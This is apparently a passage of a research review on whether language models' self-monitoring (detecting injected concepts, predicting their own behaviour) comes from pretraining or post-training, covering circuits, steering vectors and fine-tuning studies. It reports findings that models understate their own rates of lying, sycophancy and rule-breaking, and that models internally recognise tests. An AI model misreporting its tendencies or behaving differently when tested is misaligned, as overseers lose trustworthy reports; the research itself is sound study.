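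The best argument for elicitation is that the training data, a few thousand preference pairs about code or mathematics, contains no examples of injected concepts or introspection. One pass through it with LoRA seems more likely to expose an existing ability than to teach a new one. This would also explain why the subject of the preference pairs matters so little.

Training can produce abilities that no example demonstrates. Nobody labels pretraining text with a model's confidence, yet base models become calibrated, probably because calibration lowers the loss. DPO might produce the ability to detect injections as a similar side effect. Nobody has explained why it would, and Macar and colleagues say they did not identify the mechanism behind the change.

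The base model's failure is weaker evidence for acquisition because even tuned models are sensitive to the prompt. In the Qwen model that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested, the probability of "yes" after an injection was only 0.3% with a basic prompt, although the middle layers carried a clear signal. The probability rose to 39.9% when the prompt included a document on how a model could access its earlier states, while the false-alarm rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A base model might need a different kind of help. Researchers could show it a dozen labelled trials, some with an injection, and then test it on new concepts. If it detected them, DPO would only have made an existing ability easier to use.

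It is also unclear whether tuned models detect injections in particular or anything unusual. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. The tuned models Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as injections. They couldn't reliably tell these trials from real injections even when "the prompt was manipulated" was a possible answer.

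If the models are detecting anything unusual, the signal may well come from pretraining, since base models already respond to surprising text. DPO would then have to teach the models to report that signal, unless a prompt alone could get them to do so. For now, the evidence from Gemma favours a newly learned ability to report the signal, while OLMo's smaller improvement could still come largely from a change in its default answer.

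## Detecting an injected concept: the circuit and the unused capacity

Macar and colleagues also traced how the tuned Gemma 3 27B detects injected concepts. An injection turns off a group of features that otherwise make the model answer "no", and those features respond much less to injections in the base model. Post-training therefore seems to have built at least part of the circuit. But it left much of the ability unused, since several small changes make tuned models far better at detection.

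### How an injection turns off the default "no"

Each layer of a language model has attention heads and an MLP, which processes each position separately. Macar and colleagues studied the MLPs with transcoders, networks that imitate an MLP using a large dictionary of features, much as a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations. They injected concepts at layer 37 of Gemma's 62 layers and examined the later layers at the last position before the answer.

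The researchers ranked features by how strongly each one pushed the answer towards "No" and took the top 200 as candidate "gates". In ordinary text, the top-ranked gate is active just before an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no". In the experiment, it is most active when there is no injection, and its activity falls as the injection gets stronger, whether they add the concept's vector or subtract it. A graph of activity against strength therefore looks like an upside-down V.

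One transcoder feature can't produce that shape alone, so earlier features must turn many kinds of disturbance into a common signal. The researchers found hundreds of thousands of weak "evidence carriers", concentrated in the layers just after the injection. Their activity rises steadily with injection strength, and they suppress the gates. Some are specific to a subject, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite". Others normally respond to interjections and informal changes of topic.

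To test this account, the researchers changed features and measured how often the model reported an injection. When they "ablated" a feature, they set it to the value it has without an injection, not to zero. Ablating a gate therefore restores the default "no".

| Change | Injection present? | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Set gates to their no-injection values | Yes | 39.5% → 10.1% |
| Set the layer-45 MLP's output to its no-injection average | Yes | 39.0% → 24.2% |
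| Set 441,000 evidence carriers to their no-injection values | Yes | 38.6% → 13.8% |
| Give gates their values under injection | No | Up to 25.1% |
| Give evidence carriers their values under injection | No | About 10.5% |

Fewer than 200 gates have about as much effect as 441,000 evidence carriers. The gates explain much but not all of the behaviour, because setting them to the values they take under injection produced fewer reports than a real injection did. The layer-45 MLP, which contains the top gate, was the only component that significantly raised detection when its output from an injected run was copied into a run without injection.

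Ablating the evidence carriers also roughly doubled the top gate's activity, even for "monuments", a concept the model never detected. The carriers respond to that concept, but apparently not strongly enough to turn off the gate.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, found a similar separation of functions in three smaller tuned models. They either injected a concept at one of ten labelled positions in a fixed text or injected nothing, and the model had to answer with the position's label or "none". A group of 32 attention heads in the middle layers affected whether the model reported any position, and one or two heads in a later layer mainly determined which position it reported. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) also describes attention heads that respond similarly to the gates.

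In Gemma 3 27B, by contrast, no single attention head mattered much. The difference may come from where the injection happens. In Zou and colleagues' task, information about the injection has to travel from an earlier position to the answer, and only attention can move it. Macar and colleagues' injection continues up to the answer itself.

### Whether the base model has the circuit

Macar and colleagues' abstract describes the circuit as absent in base models, but their measurements are more mixed. The upside-down V is substantially weaker in the base model for two gates in layer 45, including the top-ranked one. Macar and colleagues describe the V as absent for a third gate, in layer 50.

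If the base model has no gates that respond to injections, post-training must have built that part of the readout. If it has weak ones, post-training may have strengthened an existing computation, and a good prompt or a small intervention might be enough to make the base model detect injections.

The comparison itself may also be misleading. To compare the same features, the researchers applied transcoders trained on the tuned model to both versions. If the base model registers disturbances with different features, these transcoders could miss those features. The researchers also built the concept vectors separately for each version, so the same strength setting may not produce an equally large disturbance in both.

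A weak V could also mean only that the base model has a weak default, because a gate that is barely active without an injection has little activity to lose. The base model often answers "yes" when there is no injection, so features that promote "no" are probably less active in it. Comparing the proportional drop in gate activity would help distinguish a missing default from a missing response to the injection.

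The layer-by-layer tests confirm that the base model doesn't use a detection circuit to answer, but they can't rule out an unused one. Changing the output of individual layers had no meaningful effect on detection in the base model, which Macar and colleagues take as further evidence that the circuit is missing. But the base model's answers hardly depended on the injection, so there was almost no effect to trace to a layer.

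"Substantially weaker" is the safer description. It still favours the acquisition view, because a base model that barely suppresses its gates lacks most of the mechanism the tuned model uses to answer.

### Four ways to raise detection

Researchers have raised detection in tuned models by four quite different means:

| Change | Model | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trained bias vector | Gemma 3 27B | Up by 74.7 points | 0% after |
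| Refusal direction removed | Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% → 63.8% | 0% → 7.3% |
| More informative prompt | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.3% → 39.9% | 0.2% → 0.8% |
| Fine-tuning on injections | Qwen2.5 32B | 7.9% → 95.5% | 0% after |

The bias vector is the best evidence of unused capacity. It is a fixed list of 5,376 numbers that Macar and colleagues added to the output of one MLP on every trial. They trained it on 400 concepts, using equal numbers of trials with and without an injection, and tested it on 100 others. The share of trials on which the model both detected and named the concept rose by 54.7 percentage points.

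The vector is the same on every trial, so it contains no information about whether there is an injection. The model's existing weights must distinguish the trials with an injection from those without one.

The vector seems to work partly by bypassing the gates. With it in place, the top gate is suppressed from the start, and features in the last few layers contribute more to the answer. The model still gives no false alarms, so it must have another way to reach "no" when no concept has been injected. The gate circuit is therefore only one of this model's routes to detection.

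Removing the refusal direction also had a large effect, but it may have changed only the model's default answer. After the removal, the hit rate was 63.8% and the false-alarm rate was 7.3%, which gives a d' of about 1.8. The original model's d' depends on its true false-alarm rate, which can't be exactly zero. If that rate was 0.1%, d' was already about 1.8. In that case, the tuned model could distinguish trials with and without an injection equally well before the removal, but was so biased towards "no" that it reported few injections.

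Macar and colleagues suggest that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states. To test this, they ran DPO on five tuned models with about 1,000 pairs of answers. In each pair, the preferred answer affirmed some functional counterpart to human inner states and the rejected one denied it. Detection improved in all five models, and false alarms stayed near zero. Training the models to use an emotional tone also increased reports of injections, but many more of them were false.

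The size of these effects varies by model. Removing the refusal direction helped Gemma most, while the average benefit for OLMo 3.1 was negligible at moderate injection strength. OLMo also gained the least from being trained to affirm inner states. The evidence that post-training suppresses detection is therefore weakest for OLMo, the model that provides the best evidence about training stages.

### A signal that fades before the output

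Pearson-Vogel and colleagues looked for unused capacity in a tuned 64-layer Qwen model. They injected a concept in layers 21 to 42 during the first part of a conversation, then switched the injection off and asked the model about it. They tracked the answer as it formed using the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations to show which words the model would rate most likely if it stopped at that layer.

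The signal appeared around layer 48 and was strongest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100%. It then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers, so with the basic prompt almost none of it reached the answer.

The more informative prompt included the abstract of Lindsey's paper on introspection. If we treat the table's average probabilities of "yes" as hit and false-alarm rates, d' rose from about 0.1 to about 2.2, which means the model got better at telling injected trials from control trials and didn't just change its default answer. The prompt let the answer reflect a signal that had previously faded out. Because the weights stayed the same, this improvement is elicitation in this report's sense, at least for this tuned model.

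However, the useful prompts don't follow a clear pattern. Balanced accuracy ranged from about chance to 84% across 24 prompts. The best prompt only asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and came with meaningless filler text. For Llama 3.3 70B, the informative document instead lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

It is also unclear whether post-training causes the late drop. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that it might, because developers may penalize models for claiming unusual abilities, but also that pretraining text could make such claims unlikely, or that a model may answer "no" to any sufficiently unfamiliar question. They tested none of these explanations. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar drop in two much larger tuned models, so it isn't limited to one model, but they didn't test base versions either.

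### Fine-tuning a model to detect injections

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) used LoRA to train seven tuned models to report and name injected concepts. On 121 concepts absent from training, detection ranged from 43.3% for Llama 3 8B to 95.5% for Qwen2.5 32B, with no false alarms. Before this training, no model exceeded 8.1%.

High accuracy after training doesn't imply that the models had the ability before. Fonseca Rivera and Africa themselves give a reason to expect that almost any model could learn the task. They measure how far an injection stands out from normal activity as

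SNR = α · √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v),

where v is the injected vector, α is its strength and Σ describes how activations ordinarily vary between prompts. An injection stands out if it is large compared with the normal variation in its direction. A simple linear readout can then detect it, and fine-tuning can add such a readout to a model that had nothing of the kind.

The trained detector looks specialized. In Gemma 2 9B, researchers tested it on vectors they had built by other methods. It caught at least 64% of those that pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors and at most 9% of those that didn't. A general ability to notice disturbances should have been less selective.

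Fonseca Rivera and Africa nevertheless conclude that fine-tuning redirects an existing computation. In the trained model, different injected vectors gradually turn towards a shared direction as they pass through the layers. A simple formula predicts where each vector ends up almost as well for the original model as for the trained one (cosine similarity of 0.79 compared with 0.83). But the predicted result for the original model doesn't trigger detection in the trained one. Later layers will transform any injected vector, so a predictable transformation doesn't show that the original model already had a detector. The formula's accuracy is weaker evidence for elicitation than Macar and colleagues' bias vector.

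The training also lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on grade-school mathematics from 82.8% to 13.0%. Weakening the added weights by 10% raised the score to 33.2% without reducing detection. The training made models easier to steer into wrong answers as well, so reporting a disturbance did not help them resist it.

### A push towards "yes"

All these results would be less interesting if an injection simply made a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested this in small open models by comparing the detection question with factual questions whose answer is plainly "no". In these models, a general shift towards "yes" apparently accounted for the whole effect of the injection, though the paper notes that larger models may differ.

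Macar and colleagues looked for such a push in Gemma. The concepts it detects most often tend to share a direction in the activations, and steering along that direction makes the model's ordinary answers more assertive. When they gave easily detected concepts the value of hard-to-detect ones along this direction, detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. When they instead kept the concepts' own value along this direction and swapped everything else, detection fell to 44.4%. An assertive push therefore explains part of the effect, and other directions explain a similar share.

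They also used pairs of concepts to test whether injections in opposite directions could both lead to detection. If a vector works because it points towards "yes", the reverse vector should point towards "no". For pairs of easily detected concepts, both directions triggered detection in 23.3% of cases, compared with 3.2% for hard-to-detect pairs. This is good evidence that detection doesn't depend on a single direction for "yes".

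The circuit evidence doesn't rule out the explanation in *Introspection or entropy?*, that any disturbance weakens whatever preference the model has. If so, injecting a concept in either direction would weaken "no" and produce the same upside-down V in features that promote "no". The top gate is active before many ordinary uses of "no", so it may not be specific to questions about injections. Testing whether injections also suppress it when the model is asked if the Earth is flat would help settle this.

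Lederman and Mahowald have the most direct evidence against a general weakening. They asked Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B 20 factual and personal questions, and the models normally answered "no" to nearly all of them. Injections made "yes" noticeably more common on only one of those questions for each model. Inside the models, injections mostly made "no" stronger relative to "yes" on these questions. On the detection question, they made "yes" stronger relative to "no", even in trials where the model still answered "no".

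Questions that resemble the detection prompt are more of a problem. When Lederman and Mahowald used the same set-up to ask whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, injections at one layer made Qwen answer "yes" 16.3% of the time. They also withdrew an earlier conclusion that Qwen has direct access to its own states, which they had based on Qwen reporting injections into itself more often than injections into another model. A longer prompt about Qwen itself lowered its reports to about the same level as for the other model.

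Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found mixed results. Injections moved the answers to clear factual questions by less than 0.2 points. On questions that often mislead the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, injections moved the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 points, compared with up to 39.1 for questions about the injection.

Zou and colleagues' task avoids most of these difficulties because the model must name a position or answer "none" instead of answering yes or no. Weakening the preference for "none" would make a model name positions more often, but it wouldn't help it name the right ones. The three models named the right position on 44% to 66% of injected trials on average, compared with 10% for random guessing among the positions. Accuracy was below chance when the researchers injected random vectors of the same size, and it was also low when they put the concept's word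 in the text without an injection. They had kept only the concepts that worked best in an earlier round, which raises the scores but can't explain why accuracy on new texts is so far above chance.

So a push towards "yes" probably explains the results in some small models and part of the effect in larger ones, but it can't explain how models find where the injection was.

### Detecting a disturbance without its content

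Lederman and Mahowald argue that models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is. They cite Qwen's habit of guessing "apple" and the timing of guesses. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones appeared about 43 words in when the injection was at layer 35. This timing is consistent with the model first detecting an injection, then naming the right concept only once continued steering has made that word likely enough.

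They also replaced the model's "Ok." at the start of the conversation with the name of the concept, such as "Bread." In Qwen, this raised correct naming by up to 17.7 points and detection by up to 11.4. Without an injection, the odd reply produced no false alarms, so the models weren't just reacting to strange text.

Macar and colleagues' circuit supports the idea that detecting an injected concept is separate from naming it. When the researchers turned the gates back on, detection fell by about three-quarters, but if they also made the model begin its answer with "Yes", it still named the right concept 46.2% of the time, down from 57.7%.

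Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that their Qwen model succeeded at picking the concept from a list. The list was shuffled and the model answered with a number, so steering towards "death" doesn't directly make the digit 4 more likely. Prompts that improved detection also tended to improve this choice (r = 0.68), although two larger models showed no significant correlation. Lederman and Mahowald answer that the effects of an injection can persist without the model recognizing them as an injection, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that limit.

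Even if the model can't identify the injected concept, detecting it meets this report's definition of self-monitoring, since the answer uses information about the model's internal state. But this is a limited form of self-monitoring, because the model reports only that its state was disturbed, not how. It also makes it more plausible that post-training creates the ability, since training would only have to connect a general sign of disturbance to "yes" or "no".

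### How far the task resembles ordinary self-monitoring

Users don't add vectors to a model's activations, and Macar and colleagues warn that the circuit may have no role outside this task. Singh and colleagues argue that a model can succeed without representing its own states. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size would do well on the task. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly counts as introspection if the report depends on the internal change and is not just a direct translation of that change into an answer.

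The artificial set-up lets researchers know exactly what they changed and when. However, results with Macar and colleagues' bias vector suggest that better detection of injections doesn't bring other kinds of self-monitoring with it. With the vector in place, Gemma recognized prefilled answers 16.1% of the time instead of 36.3%. False alarms also fell, from 5.6% to 3.1%, but d' still dropped from about 1.2 to 0.9. The model became less likely to mention hints that had changed its answers, and its ability to spot fabricated statements hardly changed.

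The vector makes the model's answers shorter and more assertive, which may explain the losses. Macar and colleagues note that fuller training might produce broader improvements. The unused capacity they have found so far is specific to detecting injections.

### What post-training built and what it held back

Sensitivity to the disturbance itself probably comes from pretraining, because many of the evidence carriers respond to ordinary subjects such as food and geology or to everyday interjections, and a base model needs such features to predict text. This is an inference from what the carriers represent, since the published comparisons of base and tuned Gemma examine the gates, not the carriers.

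Post-training seems to have built most of the connection between that disturbance and the answer. It gave the model a firm default of "no" and let injections turn that default off. The base model has weak versions of at least two of the gates, which suggests that post-training built on existing parts of the model.

The same default that keeps false alarms near zero also stops the tuned model from reporting many injections that it could otherwise report, as the bias vector shows. Training to deny inner states probably contributes to this in Gemma. The same training could also explain why the signal fades in Qwen's last layers, but without a base-model comparison, the fading could equally come from pretraining.

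All four ways of raising detection start from tuned models, so they show that ordinary post-training leaves the ability underused, but they are weak evidence about what the base model can do. Training the same kind of bias vector on base Gemma would be a much better test. If adding this vector of 5,376 fixed numbers made base Gemma highly sensitive to new concepts, the pretrained weights would already contain nearly everything the task needs. If the vector worked only after post-training, that would be strong evidence that post-training had built the part the base model lacks.

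## Predicting one's own behaviour

Predicting one's own behaviour, such as whether one would follow a hint or refuse a request, is a more practical kind of self-monitoring than detecting an injected concept. A model can often make these predictions from general knowledge of how AI assistants behave, so researchers look for privileged access, which a model has if it predicts its own behaviour better than a similar model can from the same information. Models show little privileged access without special training. Fine-tuning can produce it for narrow questions about a single answer, but the models in these experiments had already been through assistant training.

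### The test of privileged access

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) counts a model's knowledge of a fact as introspective if the model reports it correctly and a stronger model given the first model's training data does not. "The second digit of 9 × 4 is 6" fails this test because many models can work it out. "I am GPT-4o" probably fails too, because the training data or the prompt is likely to contain it. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applies a similar standard to sampling temperature. A model that can monitor its own temperature should judge that temperature better than another model given the same prompt and output.

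The comparison can mislead when the two models differ a lot. Suppose one model learned mostly from British text and another from American text. Asked which spelling it would use, the British model answers "colour". It predicts its own spelling better than the American model predicts it, but its answer reflects only what it learned about English. The fairest comparison is therefore with a model that behaves almost identically.

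Passing the test doesn't show how the model predicted its behaviour. Singh and colleagues argue that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient, because a model could run its usual computation for a prompt and report the result without representing anything about its own states. Doing so would still count as self-monitoring in the broad sense.

### Grammar and word prediction

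Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models, both base and tuned, without any fine-tuning. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one small way, such as "the keys are" and "the keys is". A model's direct preference is

Δ = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂),

where P is the probability it gives to each sentence. The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better, or which it would be more likely to produce, and measured how strongly it preferred one answer to the other.

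If a model can consult its own probabilities, its answers should match its own direct preferences more closely than they match those of a very similar model, but they did not. On the 294 pairs on which the models disagreed, the correlation between answers and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. The correlation was higher for more similar models, with no further increase when the two were the same model. The result was the same when models chose between two possible next words in Wikipedia sentences, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. The models judged ordinary sentences well, so they had understood the questions.

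The study's limited comparison of base and tuned versions found that, after controlling for similarity between models, a model's answers matched its own preferences no better than its counterpart's. Privileged access would have made the coefficient for these pairs negative, but it was between +0.002 and +0.026 in all six analyses and never significant. The analysis pools the answers of base and tuned models, so it can't show whether tuned models alone have a small advantage. The study's OLMo models, which were all base models, predicted themselves no better than they predicted versions trained on the same data in a different order.

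The OLMo comparison has the best control for similarity but little statistical power. Suppose a model's answers correlate at 0.25 with its own preferences, and those preferences correlate at 0.98 with its sibling's. Its answers should then correlate at about 0.245 with the sibling's preferences, a difference too small to detect. Base and tuned versions differ more from each other, so the lack of a self-prediction advantage in that comparison is more informative.

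Singh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about a test in which models learn from examples in the prompt to predict labels computed from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models. When the researchers based the labels on an arbitrary direction in the activations, so that the meaning of the text no longer revealed them, accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label.

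In these domains, neither the elicitation nor the acquisition hypothesis has an ability to explain.

### Models trained to predict themselves

Binder and colleagues found that models had privileged access to their own behaviour after fine-tuning. They trained each model on 30,000 questions about its own answers to other prompts. For example, GPT-4o continues the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" with "Togo", so if asked for the second character of its response, it should answer "o". The models couldn't write out any reasoning first. They also trained other models to predict the same behaviour, and tested all the models on kinds of prompts not used in training.

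| Model to predict | Itself, before training | Itself, after training | Another model, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.4% | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other models did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More data wouldn't have closed the gap either, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. For GPT-3.5, the advantage was only 0.8 percentage points. Before training, the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer.

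Song and colleagues object that this experiment didn't control for similarity between models, and GPT-4o and Llama are very different. A second experiment by Binder and colleagues partly answers this objection. They fine-tuned the self-predicting GPT-4o on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, which changed its behaviour, but gave it no further training in self-prediction. On new prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The two versions are closely related, so this is better evidence of privileged access than the comparison with Llama.

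Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its answer internally and then works out the property it was asked about. This would explain why the models failed at questions about longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Models also lost their advantage in predicting their own behaviour when asked whether they would give in to a hint or to a challenge such as "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

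*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* accepts that models are better at modelling themselves because they have access to their own learned abstractions, but doesn't count this as awareness of their own processing. The signal here is the answer the model would give, which even a base model has to compute to continue a prompt. The training teaches the readout, which is to report a property of that answer instead of the answer itself.

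### One answer or a general tendency

Predicting a single answer is much easier than describing how one tends to behave. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested 12 model configurations from six companies on nine sets of behaviours, including sycophancy, demographic bias, lying under pressure and breaking rules while using tools. For each situation, the model estimated how often it would behave in a given way. The table gives the average correlation between these estimates and the model's measured behaviour.

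| Information in the prompt | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI agents in general. The last column has an unfair advantage, because averaging several models' answers removes noise. But each model's own answers also correlated almost as well with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with its own (0.27). Frontier models were not detectably better than smaller ones at describing themselves.

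This wasn't because all the models behave alike. On the tests of rule-breaking in tool use, up to 97% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to each model. The figure was only about 4% on the knowledge test, where models find the same subjects hard, so a failure on that test is weak evidence.

Naming the model itself did lower the estimates of harmful behaviour. On six tests where a high rate is harmful, models put their own rate 0.15 lower on average than that of AI agents in general, on a scale from 0 to 1. On one test, they nearly always denied that they would misbehave, but still gave informative estimates for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that safety training suppresses these self-reports. If so, post-training has added a default answer, but Blandfort and Pawar didn't test base models.

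They also tried to train self-knowledge into four tuned models. Training similar to Binder and colleagues' made the models much better at predicting their own individual answers but barely changed how well they described their general tendencies.

| Model | Accuracy on single answers | Correlation for general tendencies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
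| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

Always guessing the most common answer would score 38% to 43%. Unlike Binder and colleagues' older models, Gemma and DeepSeek scored well above this before the training, so they could already predict something about their own answers. Another model might have predicted those answers equally well, so this isn't yet evidence of privileged access.

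Training the models directly on their own rates worked better, but only for the kind of rate they had trained on. The researchers measured how much more often each model agreed that it would do something when "yes" meant agreement than when "no" did. After training, Gemma's predictions of this tendency on new topics correlated at 0.95 with its behaviour, up from 0.76. The training also changed the models' behaviour, particularly Llama's, so a model can learn to accurately describe what it used to do. The gains did not spread broadly to the nine original tests. On the demographic bias test, some of the improvement came from the models becoming more typical, which makes any general description of AI fit them better.

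Blandfort and Pawar offer a plausible explanation. The activations that produce a single answer contain that answer, so training only has to connect a readout to them. A general tendency emerges over many situations and isn't present in any one computation, so a model would have to memorize it as a fact about itself. By this account, training can unlock self-prediction for single answers but has to create self-knowledge about tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar haven't yet tested this inside the models.

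### Explanations that follow changing behaviour

If training only connects a readout to the model's own answer, its self-descriptions should change when its behaviour does. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested this with the tuned model Qwen3-8B. They gave it multiple-choice questions that included a hint and asked how its answer would change without the hint. The labels came from the model's behaviour before training. The training minimized

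L = (loss on the explanations) + λ · KL(original behaviour ‖ current behaviour).

KL measures how far the model's answers have moved from the original ones, and λ sets how strongly training penalises that change. The answers still changed somewhat, so the labels were sometimes wrong about the trained model. When the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for moral judgements that depended on whether the prompt told a story in the first or third person, and 63% for refusals that depended on who the user claimed to be.

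The labels couldn't have taught the model about behaviour that appeared only during the training. The researchers ruled out the possibility that the new behaviour was easier for any model to predict. They also trained Qwen on labels from Llama 3.1 8B, which agreed with Qwen's own labels on only 53% of examples. Qwen's explanations still fitted its own behaviour best, although their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

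A likely reason is that a model's current behaviour predicts most of the labels, so the model can easily fit them by learning to consult that behaviour. This requires the labels and the behaviour to stay reasonably close. When the researchers regenerated the labels throughout training and made a fixed share of them wrong, the effect appeared only if at least 70% were right. With no penalty for drift, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better. But varying the learning rate gave results that didn't fit this account, so agreement with the labels is probably not the only condition.

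Evidence from inside the model also suggests that its answers and explanations share a computation. When the researchers copied activations between prompts, changes in the answer and changes in the explanation were strongly correlated across layers and positions (r = 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty). In another experiment, the model learned answers to nonsense questions while training on explanations for ordinary questions only. It then explained its behaviour on the nonsense questions with 90.5% accuracy.

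These results seem to conflict with Binder and colleagues' finding that Llama had no advantage in predicting whether a hint would change its answer. Whether a hint changes an answer may depend mostly on how hard the question is, which another model can judge. Guo and colleagues' model also had to predict which answer it would switch to, and that depends more on the individual model.

Guo and colleagues trained each model on one kind of cue. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used a much wider range of changes to prompts, such as renaming the variables in code. Training models to predict the effects of these changes also improved their predictions about hints, which weren't part of the training. Karvonen and colleagues don't claim that this involves privileged access. The models may have learned more about which changes affect language models in general.

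### Self-reports without self-report training

Self-prediction might also arise as a side effect of ordinary training, as calibration seems to. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 everyday questions with randomly assigned words. They then asked the model what its first or second word would be. Its predictions improved, although it had never trained on questions about its own answers.

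This experiment can't distinguish self-prediction from simple association. The question about the first word includes the original prompt, and the researchers limited the model's replies to the 50 possible words. A model that ignored the question and gave the word it had learned for that prompt would answer correctly. To avoid this problem, Binder and colleagues asked about properties of the answer, such as its second character. Asking Qwen to predict another model's first word would be a useful control.

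Naphade and colleagues also report that, on a set of four tasks, models without special training predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (p = 0.021). *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped predict its behaviour more than explanations by models from other families. Neither comparison controls for similarity between models in the way Song and colleagues recommend, so either result could reflect privileged access or simply the model's similarity to itself.

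*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) provides better evidence that accurate self-reports can emerge without training on them. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, each with random hidden preferences, such as how much noise and price matter in a washing machine. The training data contained only choices. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each feature.

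At an early checkpoint, the model's choices already followed the hidden preferences well (r = 0.82), but its reports matched its choices only weakly (r = 0.25). Later in training, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, and the learned preferences had moved five or six layers earlier in the network. In a 14-billion-parameter model that otherwise reported poorly, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers made the reports much more accurate. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the preferences have to be early enough in the network for existing mechanisms to put them into words.

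If this explanation is right, a self-report can fail even though the signal and the readout both exist, because the signal appears too late in the network for the readout to use it. When the model could reason before answering, its reports were fairly accurate throughout training, even early on, when its immediate reports were poor. The early checkpoint therefore had much of the information and could use it when given more steps, which supports the view that post-training unlocks existing abilities.

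The researchers then looked for a common cause of choices and reports. They made 32 pairs of models in which both models chose equally well but only one reported accurately, and measured how much each added component contributed to the two tasks. The contributions to the two tasks were more similar in the accurate reporters (0.34, compared with 0.08), though the two groups overlapped. The accurate reporters also needed 8 to 12 times fewer components from one task to reproduce a given share of the training's effect on the other.

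This is good evidence that the reports and the choices came from the same learned preferences. But the model could have learned these preferences as facts about a character, such as that the character dislikes noise, rather than as knowledge about itself. Smaller models also learned to choose well without learning to report accurately, so better behaviour doesn't always come with self-knowledge.

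### Why a base-model comparison is still needed

The successful experiments show what targeted training can do to a model that already follows instructions, but they can't show what assistant training did. Binder and colleagues' models predicted their own behaviour poorly before the targeted training, and no one gave the same training to the base versions of those models. Several papers use "base model" to mean the tuned model they started from.

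A direct test would be to train the base and tuned versions of one model to predict their own answers and each other's. The two versions are similar enough to reduce Song and colleagues' concern about unlike models. If the base version learned as quickly as the tuned one and gained the same advantage in predicting itself, assistant training would have added little to self-prediction. Similarly, Xi and colleagues found that base and tuned models learned to state their confidence about equally well. If only the tuned version gained the advantage, assistant training would have supplied something that self-prediction needs.

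## Internal signs of self-checking and of recognizing a test

Most tests of self-monitoring score a model's answers to questions. But a model could also check its own behaviour unprompted and never mention it, and then the only evidence would be in its activations. Two comparisons of base and tuned models looked for such evidence. The first found that words such as "BUT" and "damn" appeared in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and were rarer or weaker in those of its base model. The second found that base models already distinguish tests from ordinary use, and that the distinction becomes clearer after supervised fine-tuning.

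### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which turns a model's activations into a ranked list of words. Suppose researchers slightly change the activations, h, at one layer and position t. The final layer's activations then change too, both at that position and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of how strongly each number in the final layer responds to each number in h. The researchers averaged these tables over positions and 1,000 prompts:

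J = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t), for all t′ ≥ t.

They then applied the model's own output step, W, to the result:

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h)).

Here norm rescales the numbers and softmax turns them into probabilities. The top-ranked words are the ones that such an activation would, on average, make the model more likely to output, now or later. The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves the activations unchanged.

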